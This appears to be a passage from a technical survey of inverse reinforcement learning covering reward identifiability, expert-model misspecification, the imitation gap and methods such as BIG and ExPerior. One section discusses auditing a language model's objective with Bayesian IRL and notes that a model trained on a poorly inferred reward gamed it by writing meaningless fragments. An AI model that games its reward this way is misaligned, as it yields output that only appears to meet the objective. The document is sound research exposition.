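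| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fork to smooth floor | −1 | −1 |
| Smooth floor to loading bay | 3 | 3 |
| Fork to detour | −2 | 2 |
| Detour to loading bay | 3 | −1 |
| Fast route in total | 2 | 2 |
| Slow route in total | 1 | 1 |

The shaped rewards make the operator seem to enjoy turning onto the detour, but the operator takes the fast route equally often under either set of rewards. The h terms in PEMIRL's reward network have the same form as these potentials.

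Cao and colleagues worked out how much of the reward function remains undetermined when the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied. For any choice of long-run values for the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. A grid of 64 squares with four actions has 256 unknown rewards, one for each action in each square. The expert's complete policy supplies only 192 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each square must sum to 1. Even unlimited demonstrations therefore leave one free number per square.

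Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations from a noisily rational expert leave the same freedom in the choice of reward function, and more if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose the 2 points of expected slip damage in a caution zone come from a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points to a slip. A reward of 7 for slipping and −3 for staying upright also averages −2, so an operator with these preferences would behave the same way. But if the floor gets wetter and the chance of a slip rises to one half, the true average falls to −10 while the alternative's average rises to 2. A robot that had learned the alternative would head for the wet floor. In general, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any average under the new ones. The ambiguity does no harm in the original environment, because all these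 reward functions share the same best policies there.

A perfect expert reveals even less. If the expert takes the fast route on every trip, the learner can infer only that this route is better. If a noisily rational expert takes it 88% of the time, a learner who knows β can also infer how much better it is. A perfect expert may also never enter large parts of the environment, and the rewards there could be almost anything that wouldn't have made a visit worthwhile.

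### When a second expert settles it

The cancellation in potential shaping depends on the discount factor, so a single choice by an operator with a different discount factor can distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones. Suppose another operator has the same rewards but is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 per move. With the original rewards, the fast route is worth −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to this operator and the slow route −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. With the shaped rewards, the slow route is worth 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the operator would prefer it.

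Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same rewards can determine the reward function, except for a constant added to every reward, if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If one potential in one environment and a different potential in the other produce the same altered reward, behaviour in the two environments cannot distinguish that reward from the original.

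Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test a program can run. When only the discount factor differs, the program subtracts each action's table of transition probabilities from the first action's table and stacks the differences. The reward is identifiable exactly when the rank of the stack (its number of independent rows) is one less than the number of states. The simplified warehouse has four states, so the rank would have to be 3, but it is only 1 because the operator has a choice only at the fork. The impatient operator's demonstrations therefore rule out the shaped rewards in the table but not, for example, a different reward for reaching the loading bay, where both routes end.

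The learner also needs to know the experts' discount factors. In a small test environment with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found, for each pair of discount factors tried, a reward function that fit the behaviour. Each was unique up to a constant, but about 40% of them generalised badly to new tasks, so a unique reward function can still be wrong.

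Observing an expert who faces a deadline can provide some of the same information as observing one with another discount factor. With one move left, an expert cares only about the next reward, and with two moves left, also about the one after. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies experts with a fixed number of moves. If the outcome of every action is certain and the starting state is fixed, the expert's behaviour reveals the total reward of every trajectory, up to a constant. Finding the reward of each step takes more varied trajectories. Cao and colleagues, who extend the result to uncertain outcomes, show how identifying these step rewards can fail. On a chessboard where every move leads to a square of the other colour, adding 1 to all the black squares and subtracting 1/γ from all the white ones changes every total from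 a given start by the same amount. A starting square where the expert can also stand still would break this pattern.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, demonstrations may not reveal even the total rewards. Kim and colleagues give the extreme case, in which every action leads to a random square. An expert who values one square 10 points above the rest then acts exactly like one who values them all equally.

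Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that if a learner can place the expert in any environment, the number of environments it needs for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But some variables, such as the weather or the stock market, can't be controlled, and Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward function over such variables stays unidentifiable with any number of experts. An expert who gets 5 extra points on every sunny day has no reason to act differently, so demonstrations can't reveal the bonus.

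These theorems assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments only just meet their condition, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. A policy estimated from a few demonstrations has large errors, so in practice the environments need to differ well beyond what the condition requires.

### Contexts that look alike

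Assuming a list of possible contexts removes most of this ambiguity, because shaped rewards are excluded unless someone lists them. To tell two contexts apart, the learner then needs only one visited state where they predict different behaviour. If they predict the same action probabilities in every visited state, the demonstrations don't change their relative odds from the prior.

The caution zone and the worker zone had this problem at the fork, where both favoured the slow route by 1 point. Another floor could separate them. Suppose the operator's priorities stay the same, but the fast route there is dry and full of people. An operator worried about slips should now take the fast route, while one worried about people should take the slow one. If the margins are again 1 point and β is 2, observing one slow trip raises the probability of the worker zone from 50% to 88%.

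Demonstrations cannot settle some comparisons between contexts. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, studies agents whose choices are exact Bayesian updates of a baseline. Their behaviour shows only how much they favour one action over another within a context. By the same reasoning, recordings from caution zones and ordinary floors don't show which the operator would rather work on, unless the operator sometimes chooses between them.

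If the same actions are best in two contexts but by different margins, the contexts differ only in how often we should expect the expert to make mistakes. Evidence for one context over the other is therefore only as reliable as our model of those mistakes.

### Goals or mistakes?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer about a person's goals if it assumes nothing about how people go wrong. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner observes only the policy. Even if it knows the policy perfectly, it cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that produces the same policy.

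An operator who always uses the slow route could be a sensible person who wants to avoid slips. The operator could just as easily want to slip and reliably pick the worst way to do it, or have no preferences and take the slow route by reflex. The operator's only goal might also be to do exactly what they do at each moment. Moving the operator to another warehouse may not help, because the same explanations are available there.

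When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so a few extra lines turn a program for any explanation into a program for the policy. A few more lines turn that program into the reflex explanation, in which the planner ignores the reward and outputs the policy. The reflex explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation. Preferring simplicity doesn't rule out the explanation that the person wants to slip either, since reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs.

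They prove these two points for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the reflex one. The policy already contains the effects of every bias, but identifying which parts of it are mistakes takes extra information, and people disagree about which parts those are between cultures, within them and even with their own earlier judgements. The conjecture is plausible, but the argument depends little on it, because a preference for simplicity would give no reason to choose the sensible explanation even if it were just as short.

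### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious reply that learners do know something about people, and conclude that a learner needs a few assumptions that no observation can supply. They call one 2019 attempt promising. *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* starts by assuming that people are close to noisily rational, then adapts the planner, its model of how people plan, to fit their systematic errors. It also uses supervised learning to train the planner on examples where the reward is known.

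The two routes illustrate both ideas. Reversing the sign of every Q-value and changing β from 2 to −2 turns the noisily rational operator into the one who wants to slip, but leaves the probability of choosing each route unchanged. Requiring β to be positive rules out the operator who wants to slip, and few people would object to assuming that a warehouse operator doesn't choose the worst route on purpose.

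A habit is harder to deal with. Suppose the operator habitually treats the slow route as worth 1.5 points more than it is. On an ordinary floor, where the slow route is really 1 point worse, this operator takes it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes only that the operator is noisily rational will infer that the slow route is 0.5 points better, mistaking the habit for a preference.

If the learner can also observe the operator on floors known to be ordinary, it can measure the habit and correct for it. A slow trip on an unknown floor is then only 1.4 times as likely in a caution zone as in normal operation, and it raises the probability of a caution zone from 0.2 to 0.25 instead of 0.65. Modest assumptions can therefore be enough, but the correction works only if somebody labelled the ordinary floors correctly and the habit is equally strong everywhere. The recordings do not establish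 either condition.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate analyse errors in the expert model for IRL in general in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the two routes, a short calculation shows how wrong the model can be before the learner picks the wrong context. An operator with any positive β takes the better route more than half the time, so a learner that wrongly assumes a β of 2 still settles on the right context eventually, though it may become too confident too soon. The learner also settles on the right context if the operator has a habit worth less than 1 point. Above 1 point, the operator usually takes the slow route on ordinary floors as well, and further trips make the learner more confident that those floors are caution zones. A very unreliable operator therefore misleads the learner less in the long run than a fairly reliable one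 with a strong habit.

Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. An operator who wrongly thinks the smooth floor is wet will take the slow route even if their priorities are ordinary. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats the agent's whole model of the world, including its rewards, as uncertain and works out which actions the agent might take in a new situation.

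### Limiting the mistakes instead of modelling them

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) does not assume any pattern of mistakes. Its method requires a stated limit on how much each demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy, and keeps every reward function under which no demonstrator exceeds their limit.

In the warehouse, an operator who takes the slow route on 12 of 20 trips loses an average of 0.6 points per trip if the floor is ordinary and 0.4 if it is a caution zone. A limit of 0.5 on the average loss therefore rules out an ordinary floor, but a limit of 0.7 allows either.

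Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and the true reward function stays in it as long as the limits are high enough. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that none of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal if together they cover enough of the task. They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, so lower is better. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fits rewards to the pooled behaviour, most of which ignored the portals.

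They found a similar pattern with a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one of the tools correctly. The learned reward was higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one in 64% of comparisons with one demonstrator and 75% with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, worse than the 50% for a constant reward.

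Such a constant reward satisfies any limit, so the method still needs a way to choose among the remaining reward functions. It picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be much worse. That policy and the limits both come from outside the recordings. When nobody knows the limits, the researchers suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually. This is sensible, but it no longer guarantees that the true reward remains a candidate.

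### A context missing from the list

With a limit of 0.3 points per trip, the operator with 12 slow trips would have ruled out both contexts. When no contexts remain, a limit, a reward or the original list must be wrong. Bayes' rule provides no such check, because the probabilities it assigns to the listed contexts always sum to 1.

Suppose this operator is serving neither of the two contexts, normal operation and a caution zone. The slow route passes a charging point, which makes it worth 0.2 points more than the fast one. At a β of 2, the operator takes the slow route about 60% of the time, or 12 trips in 20. The learner considers only those two contexts and starts with them equally likely. The four more slow trips than fast ones raise the log-odds of a caution zone by 8, so the learner assigns it a probability of 99.97%.

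Yet 12 slow trips fit neither context well, since the learner should expect about 18 in a caution zone and about two in normal operation. The posterior depends only on how well the two contexts fit relative to each other, and each further trip adds 0.4 on average to the log-odds in favour of a caution zone. After 100 trips with the same share of slow ones, the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1. In general, the learner converges on the listed context whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's real behaviour, however large that divergence is.

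The error is harmless at this fork because the slow route really is better, but it causes problems when the robot applies the caution-zone rewards elsewhere and avoids safe floors that have no charging point nearby.

A simple check is to calculate how often the favoured context would produce a record this unusual. In a caution zone, an operator with a β of 2 would take the fast route on eight or more of 20 trips only about once in 740 sets. This test becomes more sensitive with more data, while the posterior only becomes more confident. But the test can't identify the cause, because a habit or a less reliable operator could produce the same record. For example, a caution zone with a β of 0.4 fits 12 slow trips out of 20 almost perfectly, and with that β the learner would be only 83% sure that the context was a caution zone.

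The learner can also add an entry for "none of these", under which every long-run share of slow trips is equally likely. If this entry has a prior of 5% and the two contexts split the rest evenly, the 12 slow trips in 20 raise its probability to 82%. The entry has little effect when the list is complete, since 18 slow trips in 20 would lower its probability to 2%. But it specifies no rewards, so a robot that settles on it has to stop and ask someone.

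Neither check helps much with only a few demonstrations. After two slow trips, the probability of "none of these" is 4%, barely changed from its starting value.

### Posteriors over a language model's objective

Training shapes what a language model tends to write, but nobody writes down the resulting objective. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to infer it. They trained models to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the real objective. For each prompt, they paired a text from the trained model with one from the original model. The learner assumes that the trained model's text usually has the higher reward, and it calculates the probability of this with the same exponential formula used for a noisily rational expert choosing between two options. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features taken from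 inside the model, and the learner estimates an approximate posterior over the weights. It receives the data in five rounds and uses each round's posterior as the next round's prior.

For a model with about a billion parameters, the posterior was much narrower after five rounds of fitting than after a single round. The log determinant of its covariance matrix, a measure of its volume, fell from −196 to −897. Accuracy at picking the trained model's text barely changed, from 76.0% with one round to 75.2% with five. Many different reward functions evidently predict the comparisons about equally well, so accuracy is a poor measure of how much ambiguity remains.

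When trained on the average inferred reward from the first round, the original model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". When trained on the inferred rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text and became less toxic by about as much as with the real classifier.

The researchers also added irrelevant keywords to some prompts. The posterior's width, a measure of uncertainty about the reward, separated the affected texts from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier alone scored at most 0.58.

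It is also unsafe to treat a narrowing posterior as evidence of less ambiguity, or any widening between rounds as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model, as Bou and colleagues do. With their formula and a Gaussian approximation, a fully converged fit cannot widen from one round to the next, because every comparison narrows the posterior or leaves its width unchanged, even if the labels are random. Exact Bayesian updating would also give the same posterior whether the data came in one batch or five, so the gap between −196 and −897 must come from extra data or from the approximation. The training results are much better evidence that the later rewards were closer to the real objective.

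*Learning from Failures* (2025) addresses the ambiguity by focusing on pairs that the reward model gets wrong or can barely separate, and using them as extra constraints on the reward. Most methods treat every comparison alike, even though easy comparisons, like steps down the aisle, fit almost any plausible reward. The hard pairs help distinguish between rewards, as the fork between the two routes does.

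These audits can still leave out the correct hypothesis. If no weighting of the features used by Bou and colleagues can express part of a model's objective, the posterior will narrow around the closest substitute. Their tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and objectives they had chosen themselves, toxicity and later helpfulness. On helpfulness, accuracy was about 73% for both the smaller and the larger model. An auditor who didn't already know the objective could not tell from that figure whether the remaining 27% was noise or a goal the features had missed.

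## When the expert sees a context that the learner does not (2021 onward)

If an expert acts on information that the learner will never have, even a perfect copy of the expert's behaviour can fail. Vuorio and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of a classic planning problem. One door has gold behind it and another has a tiger, with both arrangements equally likely. An agent earns 10 points for choosing the gold and loses 100 for choosing the tiger. Before choosing, it can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger. The experts already know where the tiger is, so they walk straight to the gold without listening.

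Over many demonstrations, half the experts open the left door and half open the right, and none of them listen first. A learner that copies them opens a door at random and averages (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 points before discounting. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, a learner that listens once and then opens the door without the tiger gets 10 − 1 = 9 points.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) defines the imitation gap as the difference between the expert's policy and the policy its imitator learns. The term now also refers to the resulting loss.

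### Why copying fails

Weihs and colleagues prove that a learner trained to match the expert's actions learns the expert's average behaviour over all the situations that look alike to the learner:

copy's P(a | o) = average of the expert's P(a | s) over all states s in which the learner observes o

At the two doors, this average is half left and half right. More demonstrations don't help, because the average is already the closest match the learner can achieve.

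A common remedy is to copy the expert first and then improve by trial and error, using rewards. Weihs and colleagues give an example in which this leaves the learner worse off than if it had never seen the expert. One door always gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a long code, which the learner can find only by trying. The other doors are unlocked. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest a penalty of 2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the best door, so it never demonstrates the code. With ten doors in all, a learner that copies the expert picks at random among the nine unlocked doors and averages −1.56. To improve from there, it must first unlearn the habit of opening unlocked doors and then find the code by chance.

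In their own method, ADVISOR, a second network predicts the expert's action in each state from what the learner can see. The learner copies the expert where these predictions succeed and relies on rewards where they fail. At the two doors, the second network could be right only half the time before the learner listened, so the learner would experiment there. ADVISOR did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and combinations of the two on a set of 13 tasks. In one of them, a search for a goal on a grid, learners also did better with experts who could see about as much as the learners could, because a less informed expert has to search too and so demonstrates searching.

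ADVISOR needs rewards during training, and so does the usual alternative, ordinary reinforcement learning that ignores the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with copying a fully informed expert. Copying takes less computation but can fail in known ways, so neither method is always better.

Giving the learner more observations can also mislead it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the example of a compass that responds to both the wind and a vehicle's true heading, which only the expert sees. The compass reading has no effect on anything, but an imitator that uses it may turn because of a gust. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish information that only the expert sees from noise that is hidden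 from the expert too, and derive an upper bound on the imitation gap when both are present.

The same problem has turned up in language models. In self-distillation, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has extra information, such as a reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a partial solution had gone wrong, a copy with the reference solution recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the model without it. The model can't see the reference, so it can learn only the copy's average prediction over the possible references, which may leave it less certain than before. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes experiments in which giving the teacher extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse in relative terms, though the same information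 helped models trained only to follow instructions.

*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) comes closest to the tiger problem. The teacher sees a close-up of the relevant part of an image, while the student sees the whole image and can call a tool to zoom in. The teacher never has to zoom, so its answers don't show the student when or where to zoom, and the student called the tool less often after training.

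### Why the context still matters when it doesn't change the reward

Vuorio and colleagues consider a learner that never observes rewards, even in training. In their model, the hidden context changes only how the world responds to actions, so gold is worth the same wherever the tiger is. They use a four-state example to show that the learner still cannot always ignore the context when inferring rewards from demonstrations.

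From the start, s₀, the expert can go left to s₁ or right to s₂. In one context, both routes continue in the same way, and the expert goes left because s₁ has the higher reward. In the other, s₁ leads back to the start and only s₂ leads on to s₃, where the expert wants to be, so the expert goes right. If the second context applies 70% of the time, a learner that pools the demonstrations and rewards each state in proportion to how often experts visit it will give s₂ 0.7 and s₁ 0.3, even though s₁ has the higher reward.

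A learner that works out each expert's context can draw two separate conclusions:

r(s₁) > r(s₂)

r(s₂) + γ r(s₃) > r(s₁) + γ r(s₀)

The first comes from the experts who went left and the second from those who went right. Together they imply that s₃ is worth more than s₀. This ordering is correct no matter how common each context is.

The learner infers the context from the transitions. If the expert goes to s₁ and then moves on from it, the context must have been the first one. The learner therefore needs the transition probabilities, which ordinary Bayesian IRL leaves out.

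### A Bayesian solution in three phases

The method is called BIG, for Bayesian solution to the imitation gap. Its first phase is a form of Bayesian IRL in which each expert i has an unknown context θᵢ. Rewards are a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights w in every context, and the experts are noisily rational:

P(a | s, θᵢ, w) ∝ exp(β Ψ(s, a, θᵢ) · w)

Ψ holds Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations (the average total of each feature), here calculated separately for each state, action and context. Multiplying Ψ by w gives the Q-values, so a small change in w does not require solving the whole planning problem again. But the best policy depends on w, so the program alternates between updating Ψ and updating w. It trains in a simulator that draws a new context for each run, and it approximates the posterior over w with a Gaussian.

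In the two-door example, this phase shows that gold is better than a tiger. It provides no information about listening, because no expert listened. IRL can easily give unvisited states rewards as low as those of states the experts avoided.

In the second phase, a person therefore specifies where exploration is allowed and roughly how large its penalty is. The program rescales the inferred rewards to a chosen range, here −100 to 10, and sets the reward for listening to k times the maximum. The true penalty of 1 point corresponds to k = −0.1. The person supplies a prior over k, but only its mean affects the result, because the learner never observes a reward that it could use to learn more about k.

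The choice of range is also an assumption. The demonstrations show that experts prefer gold to a tiger, but not that a tiger is ten times as bad as gold is good.

The third phase is to plan the best policy for a learner that starts out unsure of its context and updates its belief after every transition. This policy can include actions whose only benefit is information. The learner listens for hints because they improve its later choices, and stops once another hint would add less reward than listening for it would lose.

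### How much depends on the cost of listening

In the experiments, each hint was right 85% of the time. One hint is then not enough, because a 15% risk of losing 100 points outweighs an 85% chance of winning 10. The table shows the best plan for several assumed costs of listening, and the average return of that plan when the true cost is 1 point. (The calculation is an illustration and ignores discounting.)

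| Assumed cost per hint | k | Best plan under that assumption | Average return at the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | Listen until one door leads by three hints | 5.2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | Listen until one door leads by two hints | 4.0 |
| 20 | −2 | Listen once | −7.5 |
| 40 | −4 | Open a door at random | −45 |

Overstating the cost fivefold loses the plan only about 1 point, but with a large enough error the learner goes back to copying the experts.

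The results from Vuorio and colleagues follow this pattern. As the mean of k rose, the learner listened more and found the gold more often. At k = 1, where listening is worth as much as finding the gold, the learner kept listening and never opened a door.

A second test checked whether inferring the context matters in practice. To reach a reward of 2, the experts had to pass through one of two states, one of which carried a 1-point penalty. The route without the penalty was open in only one of two contexts, and the researchers gave that context a probability of 10%. Rewards learned with context inference led to a policy as good as one trained on the true rewards. Without context inference, the learned rewards did not distinguish between the two routes, and the resulting policy took the penalized route even when the other was open.

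The third test put the two doors in a maze that the learner saw from above as an image. Without a prior on the penalty for listening, the learner first tried a door at random. With a suitable k, it did about as well as a learner with a hand-written reward, and a range of middle values worked.

These tests are small, and they gave the method several advantages. The program used exact probabilities for the context instead of learning to infer it, and it was told which states were safe to explore. It was compared only with maximum entropy IRL without the prior, since most other remedies need rewards. So BIG shows how to act sensibly once someone has specified the penalty for exploring. Someone would still have to tell a fruit-picking robot that it may turn a fruit around with little penalty, but this is much easier to specify than a complete reward function for picking fruit.

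### Demonstrations as a prior for trial and error

A learner that does receive rewards can discover its context by acting. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a program that learns to teach, with records of how experienced teachers taught pupils with similar grades and backgrounds. The teachers also knew how each pupil learned best, but nobody recorded this. A program that copied the teachers would give every similar pupil the same mixture of methods, while one that ignored the records would have to test every possible method on each new pupil, even though the teachers only ever needed a few.

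Their method, ExPerior (short for Experts-as-Priors), uses the records to estimate how common each context is, then treats the estimate as a prior for a new pupil. Many priors could explain the same records. ExPerior picks the one closest to a flat prior μ₀ among those that fit well enough:

minimise KL(μ ‖ μ₀) subject to KL(P̂ ‖ P_μ) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, P̂ is the distribution of the recorded demonstrations, P_μ is the distribution that would result if contexts came from μ, and ε is the permitted mismatch. This is the maximum entropy principle again, applied to contexts instead of trajectories. The solution has the form

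μ(c) ∝ μ₀(c) × exp(Σ αᵢ mᵢ(c))

where mᵢ(c) is the probability of demonstration i in context c, and the program finds the positive weights αᵢ by optimisation. A demonstration that is impossible in context c has mᵢ(c) = 0 and so adds nothing to the sum. In Bayes' rule for a single context, it would rule c out. That would be a mistake here, because each demonstration may come from a different context.

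When the form of the context distribution is known, a second version of ExPerior fits the distribution's parameters directly. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also learned a prior from many tasks, but they kept their uncertainty about that prior, whereas ExPerior estimates a single one.

The learner then uses posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling:

1. Draw a context at random from the current distribution.
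2. Act for one whole episode as if that context were the true one.
3. Update the distribution using the rewards and transitions observed, and return to step 1.

Suppose the prior gives visual aids and private study an even chance of being best for a new pupil. The program tries one, measures how the pupil does, and updates the probabilities. It soon settles on the better method and spends little time on methods that no teacher used.

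### What the demonstrations are worth

Balazadeh and colleagues first tested ExPerior on bandit problems, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of paying out. The tests used ten options and 1,000 expert choices, each from an expert who faced different chances. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The table groups the problems by the entropy of the best option, which is low when the same few options are nearly always best.

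| Method | Low entropy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPerior, correct family of priors | 0.7 | 6.8 | 24.5 |
| ExPerior, maximum entropy prior | 11.6 | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| True prior | 0.9 | 7.3 | 21.5 |
| True prior, approximate sampling | 11.0 | 21.2 | 39.9 |

The maximum entropy version has to sample approximately, and it did almost as well as a learner that had the true prior but also sampled approximately. Most of its regret therefore came from the sampling rather than a poor prior. The version that fits parameters did better when it had the correct family of distributions but could fail badly with the wrong one. When it assumed a normal distribution, its regret was between 460 and 550.

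The best assumption about the experts' reliability also differed between the two versions. For experts with a β of 1, the version that fits parameters had a regret of 13.4 when it assumed the correct value and 25.0 when it assumed a β of 10. The maximum entropy version generally did best when it assumed a β of 10, even with less reliable experts. Underestimating the experts' reliability was the safer error for QVIRL, but it is therefore not safer in general.

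ExPerior's regret rose roughly in proportion to the entropy. To help explain this, Balazadeh and colleagues analysed a simpler algorithm that tries each option in proportion to its popularity among the experts and drops options that are clearly worse. With T rounds and K options, and with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most a constant times

√(T log(TK/δ)) × Σ [√(pq) / (p + q)] × (√p + √q)

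The sum runs over all pairs of different options, and p and q are the shares of experts who chose each option in the pair. If every expert chose the same option, the sum is zero. With two options, a 90/10 split gives a bound about half as large as an even split.

The bound is weaker when experts disagree. If all the options are equally popular, it is K times worse than the standard bound for a similar algorithm without experts, although the experiments showed no such penalty for ExPerior. The bound also assumes that the experts are perfect and the shares are known exactly. With real data, the simpler algorithm would never try an option that no recorded expert had chosen. If a context occurs 1% of the time, 100 demonstrations will miss it in 37% of datasets, and a learner that then met this context might never find the right action.

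Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, derived a related bound for posterior sampling. Their expert faces the same problem as the learner, which sees the expert's outcomes but not the expert's actions:

expected regret ≤ C √(T (H − I))

C is a constant, H is the learner's initial uncertainty about the best action, measured as entropy, and I is the expected reduction in H from seeing the expert's outcomes. Removing half the uncertainty lowers the bound by 29%. But the outcomes can be useless. If one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another 10%, and the learner doesn't know which is which, seeing an expert win nine times out of ten doesn't help it choose between them.

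### Navigation with a hidden goal or hazard

For longer tasks, Balazadeh and colleagues assume that the context changes only the rewards, the reverse of the assumption in BIG. ExPerior keeps a set of neural networks, each estimating Q-values for one possible context, and picks one at random for each episode. It uses the demonstrations to initialize the networks.

In the first task, an agent descends through a 30-by-30 grid, moving left or right at each step, and gets a reward only if it reaches a hidden goal in the bottom row. ExPerior beat the same type of network trained without demonstrations, whether the goal was always in one corner or could be anywhere in the row. As expected, its advantage shrank as the possible goals spread out. It also beat ExPLORe, a method that assigns optimistic rewards to places the experts visited to encourage the learner to go there.

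In the second task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 25 squares, one of which has weak ice. The agent loses 2 points for each step and 100 for hitting the weak ice, and gains 20 for reaching the goal. Only the experts can see the weak ice; the learner can't. The table gives the average reward after training with demonstrations from experts with a β of 1.

| Possible positions of the weak ice | ExPerior, maximum entropy | ExPerior, fitted parameters | ExPLORe | No demonstrations | Best possible |
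|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.5 | 12.0 | −30.7 | −14.4 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.1 | −10.6 | −20.6 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 6.0 | 5.4 | −13.0 | −20.4 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 6.0 | −4.3 | 6.0 | −23.3 | 6.0 |

Demonstrations made a large difference, and the maximum entropy version came close to the best possible score in every row. With nine possible positions, however, ExPLORe matched or beat ExPerior at all four levels of expert reliability tested, and with nearly random experts ExPerior did no better than the method without demonstrations. Balazadeh and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing ExPerior as better than its competitors in almost all cases.

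The weak ice moved before every episode, so the learner could not infer its location from past episodes. It had to find a route that was good on average over the possible positions. The theory covers a different skill, identifying a context that stays fixed.

### Listening or trying

| | BIG | ExPerior |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards seen by the learner | None | Rewards from its own attempts |
| What the context changes | How the world responds | In longer tasks, only the rewards |
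| What the demonstrations provide | A reward function | A prior over contexts |
| What someone must supply | A simulator, safe places to explore and the cost of exploring | The experts' reliability and many chances to try |

In the tiger problem, a learner that uses posterior sampling acts as if it knew where the tiger is, so it has no reason to listen. It would open a door at random on its first attempt, like the copier. If the tiger stays behind the same door for 20 episodes, this learner averages −45 in the first episode and gets 10 in each of the others, for an average total of 145. A learner that listens once, with perfect hearing, gets 199. If the tiger moves before every episode, posterior sampling averages −45 in each one.

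ExPerior therefore suits problems where mistakes do little harm and the context stays the same for a long time, such as choosing teaching methods for a pupil over a school year. BIG is the better model for a robot that must never meet the tiger.

### Missing observations in medical records

Sometimes the goal is only to understand an expert's past decisions, not to copy them. Benac and colleagues ask how much information would have to be missing from a dataset for the doctors in it to have been acting almost optimally. That information, such as a doctor's impression at the bedside, may be of a kind the dataset never recorded. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) addresses a different problem, in which parts of a recorded trajectory are absent, for example because a vehicle lost its GPS signal. There the learner knows what kind of information is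 missing and can add up the probabilities of everything that might have happened in the gap.

The method, minimum-perturbation IRL, gives each patient n a personal adjustment zₙ to a shared reward:

reward for patient n = r(x, a) + Σ κₖ(x) zₙ(k, a)

Here x is the recorded observation and a is the treatment. Each κₖ is close to 1 for observations near a certain point and close to 0 far from it, so an adjustment can make a treatment more attractive for one patient in one kind of situation. The program first fits the shared reward alone, as ordinary IRL would. It then holds that reward fixed and searches for small adjustments that make the recorded treatments look nearly optimal. The average size of these adjustments measures how much context may be missing.

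The freezing ensures that the adjustments explain only what the recorded data cannot. The form of the equation also fixes how strongly zₙ affects the reward. Otherwise, the program could halve every adjustment and double its effect, making it seem that half as much was missing.

Benac and colleagues first tested the method on simulated navigation, where they knew what information the learner was missing. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact decided one left-or-right turn, 1.1 when one fact decided two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts decided one turn each. The adjustments were concentrated around the junctions, and grouping similar adjustments recovered the hidden contexts.

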